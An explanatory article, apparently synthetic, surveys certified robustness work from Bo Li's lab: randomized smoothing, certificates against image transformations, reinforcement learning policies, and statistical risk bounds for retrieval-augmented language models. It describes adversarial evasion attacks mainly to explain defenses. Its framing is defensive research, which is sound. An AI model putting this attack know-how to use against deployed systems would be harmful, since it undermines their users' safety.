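# Certified robustness research from Bo Li's Secure Learning Lab

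## What a robustness certificate promises, and the case for it over tested defenses

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning security that tries to prove how well a model withstands attack. A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same, or that its performance stays above some bound, under every attack in a stated set. The alternative is an empirical defense, which its designers test by running known attacks and counting the failures. Most work on certified robustness concerns image classifiers.

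Bo Li built the Secure Learning Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which lists Bo Li as an associate professor. The lab's main papers on certificates, which date from 2020 to 2023, extend the proofs from small pixel changes to transformed images (a method called TSS), reinforcement learning policies (CROP) and poisoned training data (RAB and COPA). Meta hired Bo Li and two fellow co-founders of the AI security startup Virtue AI in June 2026 (전, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, 2026). By October, Meta was letting its Virtue AI hires go (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

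### Attacks, threat models and certificates

In an evasion attack, someone alters a trained model's input to make the model answer wrongly. The change can be too faint for a person to see. In the standard example, adding a little computed noise to an image of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon". *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), the lab's survey of certified robustness, reports that such attacks succeed almost every time against networks with ordinary training. A later version of the survey includes a leaderboard running to August 2022.

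A proof needs a precise account of what the attacker may do, called the threat model. The attacker in the survey knows everything about the model, including its weights, but can move the input only a limited distance, measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full limit at once. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step in an ordinary image is 1/255.

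A certificate for an input x with certified radius r guarantees that the model gives every input within distance r of x the same answer it gives x. This guarantee doesn't involve the true label, which researchers use when they score a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks researchers tried.

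Finding such proofs is hard. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues estimate that exact methods can handle roughly 100,000 neurons in networks trained with verification in mind, and 10,000 in others. Faster methods compute loose bounds layer by layer, but the looseness compounds, and past about ten layers they certify nothing useful. By August 2022, only one family of methods, randomized smoothing, had certified anything on ImageNet, the large collection of everyday photographs that the field uses as its hard test.

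### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing replaces the classifier F with a majority vote of F over noisy copies of the input. The proof applies to this vote and doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. For changes measured in the l2 norm, the procedure is as follows.

1. Make many copies of the input x, and add to every pixel value of every copy independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
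2. Run F on each copy and count the answers. The winning class, A, is the smoothed model's answer.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound pA on the probability that F answers A under this noise, and an upper bound pB on the probability of the runner-up.
4. If pA exceeds pB, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The formula comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

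The vote at x constrains the vote at a nearby point because the two clouds of noisy copies overlap heavily. Nobody knows where in the cloud F answers A, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement consistent with pA. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, the worst case is that F answers A on one side of a plane and the attacker pushes the input straight towards the other side. A push of length t lowers A's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ). The two bounds are equal at t = r.

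If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. An attacker who changes the image by a distance of 0.5 can't reduce A's share of the vote below about 91%. At 1.16 the two classes could tie, and beyond that the proof no longer applies. A larger σ increases the radius proportionally if pA and pB stay the same, but the added noise also obscures the image, so accuracy on clean images falls.

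Computing the exact probabilities would take an integral over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Sampling only estimates them, so step 3 uses bounds instead of raw vote shares. Standard binomial statistics give bounds that fail with a probability of at most, say, 0.001. The resulting 99.9% confidence applies to the random draw of noise, not to the attacker's chance of success. If an input is not robust, at most about one run in a thousand will certify it by mistake. When the bounds hold, the certificate covers every change inside the radius.

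Sample size therefore limits what smoothing can certify. Even if all 100 copies vote for A, the 99.9% lower bound on pA is only 0.933, which at σ = 0.5 caps the radius at 0.75 (taking pB as 1 − pA). With 100,000 copies, the cap rises to about 1.9. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, consider smoothing too slow for checking live inputs, and point out that researchers commonly certify only 1% of the ImageNet validation images because the runs take time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are less concerned about the time, since the runs are independent and a user can spread them over any number of processors. They are right about users with large clusters, while Mangal, Leino and colleagues are right about users who need an answer from a car's camera.

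### The argument for proofs, and the replies to it

The lab first argues that tested defenses keep failing because researchers design new attacks adapted to each one. Cullen and colleagues, whose paper criticizes how the field presents certificates, describe the same pattern. In their account, adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, stopped the early one-step attacks. Attackers then switched to multi-step attacks, researchers countered those with defensive distillation, and attackers got past that too.

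Neither side denies that many tested defenses were later broken. This shows that many published tests were weak, but not that testing cannot work, and the lab's own survey contains some evidence in favor of good tests. Li and colleagues note that, among models small enough for exact verification, networks with strong empirical defenses are often provably robust. The ranking of those defenses by proof also agrees with their ranking under strong attacks such as projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for the most damaging change. Among the ways of training smoothed models compared in the survey, adversarial training usually produced the best certified accuracy. Careful attack tests therefore seem to be a good guide to robustness, at least for models small enough to verify exactly.

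Attack tests overestimate a model's robustness when they miss failures, while proof methods underestimate it when they fail to certify inputs that are in fact robust. For a given model and threat model, the true robustness lies between the two estimates. Where safety is at stake, the argument goes, it is better to underestimate robustness than to overestimate it.

In August 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour images, was 40.06% against per-pixel changes of up to 8/255. The best accuracy under strong attacks was above 65%, and accuracy on unaltered images was above 90%. Different models held these records, so the 40% and 65% figures are not lower and upper bounds on any one model's robustness. But a developer at the time had to choose between a guaranteed accuracy of about 40% and a measured accuracy above 65% that might not hold, and many would understandably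 choose the second.

Some of the gap comes from a theoretical limit. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius for every network. Mangal and colleagues answer that a developer only needs to certify the network they choose to train. If inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, as they appear to in standard datasets, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size ε. Leino, one of those colleagues, showed in 2023 that some such classifier can also be checked exactly and quickly using its Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes). They acknowledge that training one is much harder than showing it exists, because approximating that ideal function takes more capacity than a merely robust model would need. Still, they report that the best certified accuracy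 from methods without sampling had risen by more than half on CIFAR-10 within a few years, and that such methods had by then reached ImageNet. Several of these researchers develop Lipschitz-based methods themselves, which may make them more optimistic.

The lab's main argument is that a proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues state this precisely. They assume that differently labelled inputs lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input. Under these assumptions, a model's certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who can change an input by at most ε, whatever the method. A finite test set gives only an estimate of this bound, but standard statistics can bound the estimate's error. Attack tests offer no comparable guarantee, because their results hold only for the attacks that the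 testers ran.

One gap is that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited rounding errors to fool some exact verifiers. A more common complaint is that the budget is artificial, since real attackers need not keep to small pixel changes and many could not control every pixel anyway. Mangal and colleagues reply that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement, because a model that fails on invisible noise is hardly fit for harder cases. They add that "looks the same to a person" has no formal definition to prove things about, and that using a second network to judge similarity gives the attacker a second network to fool. Their reply seems right, and it explains why researchers prove what they prove, but it leaves open how much a buyer should care about these proofs.

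### Stable is not the same as correct

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics of certificates but dispute how people interpret them. A certificate gives the distance within which a classifier's answer stays the same, but it doesn't show whether that answer is correct. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with an expected vote share of 0.75. If the runner-up gets the other 0.25 and σ is 0.5, this useless model has a certified radius of about 0.34 on every input. Certified accuracy exposes such a model because it counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires a labelled test set, and the inputs a model receives in service have no labels.

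A certificate also doesn't show that an input is clean. Suppose a photograph of class A has a certified radius of 1.16, and an attacker moves it by 3, to a place where the smoothed model answers B by a comfortable majority. The altered photograph then gets its own certificate for the wrong answer. Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to directly contradict this: if a model certifies its prediction on x, then x is not an adversarial example.

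The two papers agree once their assumptions are stated. The theorem assumes that the attacker has moved the input by at most ε and that the certified radius is at least ε. The original photograph must then lie inside the certified region, so it received the same answer and the attack changed nothing. (The answer may still be wrong, if the model was wrong to begin with.) In the example, the attacker moved the input by more than ε. Cullen and colleagues explicitly concede the case where the attacker stays within ε. The remaining dispute is whether real attackers do so, which no theorem can settle.

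They also worry that published certificates may help an attacker, who can skip searching within a certified radius because no change that small will succeed. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible for a company that hides its model behind an interface, but it does less against the attacker the threat model assumes, who has the full weights and can compute the radii.

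Cullen and colleagues fear that a company which believes its defense is "guaranteed" will skip other precautions, and they call the likely result "security theater". They answer two objections. The first is that any improvement helps, even an incomplete one. They grant this but expect the false confidence to outweigh the gain. The second is that researchers currently write for technical readers and are not responsible for how the public interprets their terms. They reply that industries relying on AI also employ non-technical people, who will overestimate the protection. Both replies are guesses about behavior, supported by an analogy with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, where critics warned that promises of privacy could turn into advertising. The paper offers no study of people who use certified models. In any case, it would take little effort to follow the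 paper's request to state the threat model, the size of the change and the kind of data each time the word "guarantee" appears.

### Why large images defeat the l2 radius

A limit that is harder to overcome comes from geometry. If an attacker may change each of an image's d pixel values by up to e, the image can move by an l2 distance of up to e√d. An l2 certificate of radius r covers all such changes only if e√d is at most r, so the largest per-pixel change it certifies is r/√d, which shrinks as d grows if r stays fixed.

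A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, the square root of which is about 388. Dividing the radius of 1.16 from the example above by 388 gives 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the same radius would still cover about five steps. A certificate against changes of eight steps on the larger image would need an l2 radius of about 12. At σ = 0.5, that requires a pA so close to 1 that no feasible number of samples could establish it, and raising σ enough to compensate would add enough noise to obscure the image.

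Li and colleagues report that no other choice of noise is known to give smoothing a larger per-pixel radius than Gaussian noise with this conversion. They also report that several theoretical results show the difficulty is intrinsic to any method that uses only pA and pB. Consistent with this, the best certified accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard in August 2022 was about 38% for per-pixel changes of a single brightness step.

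Any way around the barrier would have to use more information about the model than two probabilities. The lab's double sampling method also collects votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case arrangements that the plain formula has to allow for. In the survey, Li and colleagues describe the resulting l2 certificates as tighter and extend the method to tighten per-pixel certificates. This is only a partial answer, since they still list high-dimensional per-pixel robustness among the field's open problems.

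### Guarantees for language models

The survey lists large language models as a subject for future certificates, and in 2024 the lab developed a different kind of guarantee for them. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) covers models that retrieve relevant examples from an external collection before they answer. A developer fixes the settings, such as how many examples to retrieve and how many answers to generate, and runs the system on calibration questions with known reference answers. Each result gets a risk score between 0 and 1, for instance one minus its word overlap with the reference. The method uses the average score to compute an upper bound on the system's true average risk that holds with a chosen confidence. If the average is 0.20 over 1,000 calibration questions, the bound at 90% confidence is about 0.23.

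In tests on four datasets, the bounds stayed above the risk that Kang and colleagues measured, sometimes by as little as a thousandth. They also prove that retrieval lowers the bound if the retriever and the model are good enough, though the proof treats the language model as a single-layer transformer. The basic guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and an extension allows limited drift in that source. Unlike the smoothing certificate, which is a worst-case proof, C-RAG gives a statistical bound on average risk. The answer to any one prompt, including one that an attacker wrote, can therefore be far worse than the bound without contradicting it.

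## Guarantees against rotated, blurred and brightened images

A certificate against small pixel changes doesn't protect against a tilted camera or even a brightened picture. If an attacker adds 0.4 to every value of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and no value hits the maximum of 1, the image moves by an l2 distance of about 155, while ordinary certified radii are around 1. A person would still see the same photograph, only paler. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the usual norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images.

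Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, answer the objection by randomizing the transformation instead of the pixels. An attacker who brightens an image controls a single number, the amount of brightening. TSS therefore brightens or darkens each copy of the image by a random amount before the vote, and the certified radius is measured in units of brightness. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) published the same idea that year in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

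If the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the usual radius formula covers every change up to 0.4 once pA exceeds 0.841, so a vote of about 84% is enough to certify a movement of 155 in pixel space. Large images don't limit this certificate as they do per-pixel certificates, because the brightness noise has one dimension regardless of the number of pixels.

### When two changes make one

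The proof depends on how the attacker's change combines with the random one. The attacker applies a transformation φ to the image x with parameter α, and the smoothed model then applies φ again with a random parameter β. Li and colleagues call φ resolvable if the two steps always equal one application to the original image with some other parameter γ:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ)

γ must also vary smoothly with β and never take the same value for two different βs. If γ is α + β, the transformation is additive. For example, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. The vote on the attacked image is then a vote on the original image under shifted noise. As with pixel noise, the overlap between the shifted and unshifted noise limits how much the vote can change.

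Gaussian blur is additive too. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve, and two blurs in a row add the variances of their curves. Li and colleagues measure blur by this variance, so a blur of 36 has weights with a standard deviation of 6 pixels. Blur can only be positive, which makes the exponential distribution a natural choice of noise. With rate λ, and taking pB as 1 − pA, the certificate covers every blur below

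(1/λ) · ln(1/(2(1 − pA)))

Adding a blur of α shifts all the random blurs upwards by α. An exponential distribution keeps its shape above any threshold, so the shift multiplies the probability of every region above α by e^(λα) and leaves zero probability below α. In the worst case, all of the classifier's wrong answers lie above α, and their share grows from 1 − pA to (1 − pA)e^(λα). Class A keeps its majority as long as this share stays under one half. With a mean blur of 10 (λ = 0.1) and pA = 0.99, a blur of 36 can raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to about 37%, and the guarantee holds up to a blur of about 39.

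Certification depends heavily on the mean of the exponential noise. To certify a blur of 36, pA must exceed 99.96% if the mean is 5 but only 98.6% if the mean is 10. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified no images with a mean of 5 and 51.6% with a mean of 10. A mean of 20 relaxed the requirement further, but the heavier blur hurt the classifier, and certified accuracy fell to 48.4%. They also tried uniform noise and the positive half of a Gaussian, each with the same variance as the exponential, but exponential noise gave the largest average certified blur on every dataset.

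Shifting an image sideways is additive if the image reflects at its edges, but not if black fills the gap, because pixels that leave the frame are then lost. Contrast is harder to handle because changing it multiplies every pixel value, which also changes the effective size of any brightness noise that follows. The combination of contrast and brightness is still resolvable, and TSS handles it with an extra step that first bounds how much this rescaling can lower pA.

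### Rotation and scaling

Rotation fails the test, though only just. After a rotation by 15 degrees, most of the turned pixels fall between the points of the grid, so the software must blend neighbouring values to fill it. A second rotation by 15 degrees blends them again, and the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30. Resizing has the same problem. Li and colleagues call the difference interpolation error. For such transformations, which they call differentially resolvable, they go back to pixel noise and use it to cover the gaps between sampled angles:

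1. Choose evenly spaced angles across the range, and rotate the original image to each of them.
2. Run ordinary smoothing, with Gaussian noise on the pixels, on every rotated copy. All of them must get the same answer. Call the smallest certified radius R.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the l2 distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest sampled one.
4. If M is less than R, every possible rotation lies inside the certified region of some sampled copy, and the certificate covers the whole range.

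Step 3 is the hard part because there are infinitely many angles between two samples. TSS places a second, finer set of angles in each gap and measures the distance from the image at each fine angle to the sampled images at both ends of the gap. Between the fine angles, it relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. TSS computes this constant from the image, and it is larger when neighbouring pixels differ strongly. Pixels far from the centre count for more because they move farther. Corners that rotate out of the frame would cause sudden jumps in the distance, so TSS blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle. This removes about a fifth of a square image.

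The two levels save a lot of computation because the classifier's vote is needed only for the first set of angles. In one CIFAR-10 setting, Li and colleagues used 556 angles with 200 finer ones in each gap, and bounding the distances took under two seconds per image. A single-level scheme of the same precision would have needed votes on about 111,000 rotated images.

Large images still need many angles. On ImageNet, the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and each angle got at most 10,000 noisy copies. This caps R at about 1.6 even if the model classifies every copy the same way, and neighbouring rotations must be closer together than that. To save time, the program stops sampling an angle as soon as its radius is safely above M, and stops checking the image at the first angle that fails.

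### What TSS certified, and what attacks found

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, at 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, they certified 63.6% of the images for rotations within 30 degrees, while DeepG, an earlier method that bounds the network's outputs with linear functions, certified 10.6%. They got the 10.6% figure by running DeepG themselves on the models supplied with its code, with about 1,000 seconds per image, so the two results come from different models as well as different methods. For rotations within 10 degrees, the gap was much smaller, at 70.6% against 62.5%. DeepG's guarantee also has no sampling error, but the method was too slow to run on ImageNet.

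The table gives the ImageNet results. "Under attack" means the share of images still classified correctly after the stronger of two adaptive attacks. The undefended model scored 74.4% on unaltered images.

| Transformation | TSS certified | TSS under attack | Undefended model under attack | TSS on unaltered images | Seconds to certify one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness within 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 45 |
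| Brightness and contrast within 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 72.2% | 326 |
| Gaussian blur up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 46 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% | 73.0% | 162 |
| Rotation within 30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 2,358 |
| Scaling within 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 1,201 |
| Rotation within 30 degrees and brightness within 20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% | 45.8% | 2,476 |

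The case for TSS is strong for brightness changes. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about two points, and almost all the images it still classified correctly under attack also have a proof of robustness. However, the undefended model was trained only on clean data, while the TSS model was trained on randomly brightened images, so some of the 52-point advantage under attack may come from that training. A fairer comparison would have used an unsmoothed model trained on the same brightened images.

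TSS looks much worse against rotation and scaling. Under a simpler attack that tried 100 random angles per image, the undefended model kept 40.0% accuracy and TSS kept 37.8%, and under the adaptive attacks the two were nearly equal. Under scaling, the undefended model was ahead by about 13 points. Li and colleagues correctly point out that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to fool even an undefended model, and that TSS pulls ahead once the attacker can also change the brightness. But a developer worried only about rotation would give up 28 points of accuracy on unaltered images for a proof that covers 30.4% of them.

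Attack tests are also less likely to miss failures that a better attacker would find when the attack is a rotation, which has only one parameter. A hundred random tries over a range of 60 degrees land about 0.6 degrees apart on average, which is close to an exhaustive search. A better search would probably lower the undefended model's 37.0% only slightly. Missed failures are far more likely when the attacker can change individual pixels, because the search then covers 150,528 dimensions.

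Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the pixel noise needed to certify against rotation but not against brightness changes. When Li and colleagues halved this noise, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 46.2% to 55.6%, but certified accuracy for rotation fell from 30.4% to 9.8%. Doubling the original noise lowered both.

### Point clouds and combined sensors

A lidar sensor records its surroundings as a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space. A point cloud is easier to rotate than an image because it has no pixel grid. Each point gets new coordinates, with no blending and so no interpolation error. An attacker could rotate or shift the cloud by turning or moving the sensor. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) extends the lab's method to point cloud classifiers.

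Rotations of a point cloud about a fixed axis are additive, so the standard radius formula applies directly to the angle. Rotations about arbitrary axes are not additive. Turning an object 10 degrees about one axis and then 10 degrees about another gives a single rotation, but adding the two doesn't give its angle and axis, so Chu and colleagues needed a separate sampling method for this case. They certified 69.2% of test objects against any rotation within 10 degrees. For twisting about the vertical axis by up to 20 degrees, they certified 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for the earlier DeepG3D, whose guarantee has no sampling error.

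Tapering, which narrows an object towards one end, isn't resolvable even here, because two tapers in a row produce a squared term that no single taper has. Chu and colleagues sample taper values and cover the gaps with noise on the points, as TSS does for rotated images, but the samples can be far apart. Suppose the range of tapers is R in each direction, the cloud has N points and the certified radius at every sample is r. Then dividing the range into R√N/(2r) steps is enough. For 1,024 points, a range of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, that is 16 steps.

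Vehicles often combine a camera with a lidar, and an attack on one sensor may not fool the other. *COMMIT* (2024) gives the first certificates against such transformations for systems that fuse several sensors. In its tests, the fused models were more robust than single-sensor models, and their robustness depended considerably on how they combined the sensors.

### Beyond the listed transformations

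TSS replaces one threat model with several others, and each certificate covers only the transformations on its list. The brightness certificate assumes that pixel values can rise above 1, but a real image file caps them at 1. Li and colleagues say the method can be extended to include this clipping, but their experiments leave it out. To allow for an attacker who rotates an image imperfectly, they certified rotation, brightness and a small additional pixel change together. The ImageNet score hardly changed, at 26.6%, but the additional pixel change was limited to an l2 distance of 0.05.

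They also explain that adding a new transformation involves identifying its parameters, checking whether it is resolvable, and sampling whatever is not. In principle, the method can cover all the transformations at once. But each parameter that needs sampling multiplies the number of samples, and they argue that combining more than two transformations produces images that people can hardly recognize either.

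TSS has no certificate for fog, snow or frost, which have no simple formula. Li and colleagues tested a TSS model, trained on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, on about 20 such corruptions at their highest severity. On CIFAR-10 it scored 67.4%, slightly above the 65.6% of AugMix, a leading training method without certificates. On ImageNet it scored 21.9%, below AugMix's 25.7%. TSS training therefore gives some robustness to changes its certificates don't cover, though no more than a good empirical defense does.

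*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extends certification to more transformations. It trains a second neural network to imitate a transformation, combining the image and the transformation's parameter by addition in a hidden layer. Extra noise in that layer makes the imitation resolvable, so a smoothing proof applies to it. On CIFAR-10, GSmooth reached certified accuracy of 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur, none of which TSS could handle. Results were mixed on transformations that TSS already covered. GSmooth reached 67.4% against TSS's 63.6% for Gaussian blur, but 65.6% against 70.6% for rotation within 10 degrees. The paper reports no ImageNet results.

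Hao and colleagues prove that the certificate also holds for the real transformation, with a slightly smaller radius, if the imitation error stays below some ε. The theorem assumes this bound, which must be shown separately to hold for every image and parameter value. Without this, the guarantee is weaker than one for a transformation with an exact formula.

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, work only with resolvable transformations but can combine them more freely, and they report higher ImageNet scores than TSS in several cases. For shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, their method scored 49% and TSS scored 28%. The two were almost equal for brightness, at 69% and 68%, and tied for blur. The 21-point gap for shifts is more likely to come from differences in training or in the choice of noise than from a better theorem, because in the simplest additive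 case, with Gaussian noise, their own derivation gives the same bound as TSS. Li and colleagues had reported 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, using 100,000 copies per image where Korzh and colleagues used 1,000.

Other researchers at the University of Illinois reject smoothing for this purpose. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues object that it has sampling error and can require 10,000 runs of the model per image. The amount of computation seems the more serious problem, since more samples can make the error as small as the user likes. Their alternative splits the range of angles into many small intervals, computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take in each interval, and passes these bounds through the network. They wrote a program that computes the pixel bounds fast enough to use in training, which makes the network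 easier to certify.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues certified 63.2% of all 10,000 test images for rotations within 10 degrees, with no sampling error, in about half a second per image. TSS, by Li and colleagues, had certified 70.6% of 500 test images, taking 53 seconds per image on slower hardware. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly. For many uses, a model that needs only one run per image would be worth the loss of seven percentage points.

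The method has not scaled as far as smoothing. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best network was certified on 17.4% of images for rotations within only 5 degrees. The method did better on a driving task, where a network predicts the steering angle from a camera image that may be tilted by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the proven bound on the average error was about 98 degrees, too loose to be useful. Certified training lowered the bound to 8 degrees and also reduced the average error on untilted images from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees.

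## Guarantees for reinforcement learning policies given altered observations

A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it faces next. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and its return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game. Fooling an image classifier once doesn't change the next image it receives, but making an agent steer left instead of right can change every later state. A certificate therefore has to account for all the sequences of states that could result from an attack.

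*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies agents trained by Q-learning. A Q-function, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A deep Q-network is a neural network that computes this estimate for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

In CROP, the attacker can change the agent's observation at every step by up to ε in l2 norm. This doesn't change the true state, just as altering a self-driving car's camera image doesn't move the car. Wu and colleagues want to guarantee that the agent takes the same action in a given state as it would without the attack, and that its return stays above a lower bound.

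### A radius for each decision

The first algorithm, LoAct, applies randomized smoothing to the Q-function. It averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. It then rescales the averages so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the best action has a rescaled average of q1 and the runner-up q2, the certified radius is

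r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2))

This is the classifier formula with average values in place of probabilities. It still holds because an attack can shift a rescaled average value no further than it could shift a probability.

If σ = 0.1 and the averages are exactly q1 = 0.7 and q2 = 0.5, then r = 0.05 × 0.524, or about 0.026. With 10,000 copies and the paper's 95% confidence level, each average has a margin of error of about 0.012, which reduces the radius to about 0.023. LoAct can't certify any radius if the two averages are less than about 0.024 apart.

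The true range of a Q-network's outputs is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from sampled games. Because an unseen state could produce a value outside the estimated range, they clip every output to that range before averaging. The certificate then holds for the clipped network whatever range they chose. A bad estimate only makes the method less useful. Too wide a range pushes the rescaled values together and shrinks the radius, while too narrow a range can clip the values of the two best actions to the same number.

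### Two ways to put a floor under the return

The second algorithm, GRE, treats a whole episode as a single function whose output is the return. It plays 10,000 episodes, adding fresh noise to the observation at each step, and records the returns. Over H steps, the attacker's changes have a combined l2 norm of up to ε√H. GRE guarantees that the p-th percentile of returns under attack is at least the p′-th percentile of the unattacked noisy returns, where

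p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

With σ = 0.1, ε = 0.005 and 500 steps, the certified median is about the 13th percentile of the unattacked returns. An agent that scores at least 20 points in 87% of noisy episodes therefore has a certified median of about 20. With the same σ and number of steps, the method stops working when ε reaches about 0.015, because p′ is then too small to bound from 10,000 episodes.

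GRE also gives a lower bound on the mean return, but in this example the bound is the unattacked mean minus 89% of the range of possible returns. Wu and colleagues consider the bound too loose for practical use.

The third algorithm, LoRE, searches every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause:

1. Play one episode with LoAct's smoothed policy and no attack. At each state, compute how large a change the attacker would need before each alternative action becomes possible.
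2. Put the alternatives in a queue, with the smallest required change first.
3. Raise ε to the first value in the queue, take that alternative action, and play on from there, branching wherever the current ε allows other actions.
4. Record the lowest return among all finished branches as the floor for that ε, and go back to step 3.

LoRE avoids GRE's √H penalty, but its search tree can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues limited LoRE to 200 steps on Atari games and 10 steps on the other tasks, and some runs still took four to five days. When no reward is negative, the search can drop any branch whose total reward has already reached the current lower bound.

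The search is also seriously restricted because it needs a deterministic environment, in which the same actions always lead to the same states, and its floor applies to only one starting state. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out that an agent in a deterministic Atari game could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations. No change to the observations could hurt such an agent, but it would be useless anywhere else, so they added randomness to their own Atari tests.

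LoRE's stated confidence is also weak. Each state that the attacker could exploit adds a separate 5% chance of error, so the overall confidence is about 60% with 10 such states and almost zero with 200. Wu and colleagues reply that attackers can usually alter only a few steps, but their own threat model lets the attacker alter all of them. Lowering the allowed error rate to 5 in 100 million per state would fix this. A search of a million states would then keep 95% confidence, and the margin on each average would widen only from 0.012 to 0.029.

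LoAct and LoRE are slow because the agent has to run its network on thousands of noisy copies of the observation before every action. Processing 10,000 copies took 2 to 9 seconds in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A GRE agent draws noise only once per step, so it runs as fast as the original agent.

### What CROP certified

Wu and colleagues tested six training methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They tested nine on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Highway, a driving simulator. RadialRL, one of the strongest methods, trains the network to minimize an upper bound on its loss under attack. SA-MDP penalizes the network if a small change to the observation could alter its preferred action. Its CVX version computes this penalty with a convex relaxation, and its PGD version computes it with an attack.

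On Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, RadialRL had the largest certified radius at every noise level up to σ = 1, where it reached 1.6. With more noise, its radius shrank, while the radii of both versions of SA-MDP kept growing and overtook it, passing 2.0 at σ = 4. Wu and colleagues describe the observations as colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. A change of 1.6 spread evenly over all the values in such an image would alter each by little more than one brightness step in 255.

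On Pong, SA-MDP (CVX) was strongest, but almost all the agents needed much weaker noise, with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The certified radius was low while the ball flew towards the opponent, rose as the ball came back, and dropped sharply once it left the screen. Wu and colleagues suggest that training could concentrate on the states with small radii. That seems doubtful for Pong, because by their own account the agent's choice hardly matters in many of these states.

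The reward certificates were much better on Freeway than on Pong. On Freeway, with observation changes of up to 1.2 at each of 200 steps, LoRE guaranteed RadialRL at least 2 points at σ = 0.75 and 1 point at σ = 1. Over the same 200 steps at σ = 0.75, GRE couldn't certify anything for changes above about 0.18 per step. On Pong, LoRE certified a reward above zero only for weak noise and a small range of attacks.

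CARRL, which picks the action with the best guaranteed value, works only when observations consist of a few numbers. It did well on CartPole under stronger noise and on Highway under weaker noise, but RadialRL had better reward certificates on Highway when the noise was strong.

To check the bounds, Wu and colleagues attacked the agents with projected gradient descent (PGD) at every step. No attack pushed a return below its certified floor. Over a wide range of ε, the attacks pushed returns down to LoRE's floor, so no valid floor could be higher there. On Highway, a clear gap remained between the attacked returns and the floor for RadialRL and CARRL under strong noise, which could come from weak attacks or loose bounds. Some agents earned the same return under attack but had very different certificates.

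### Attackers who adapt during the episode

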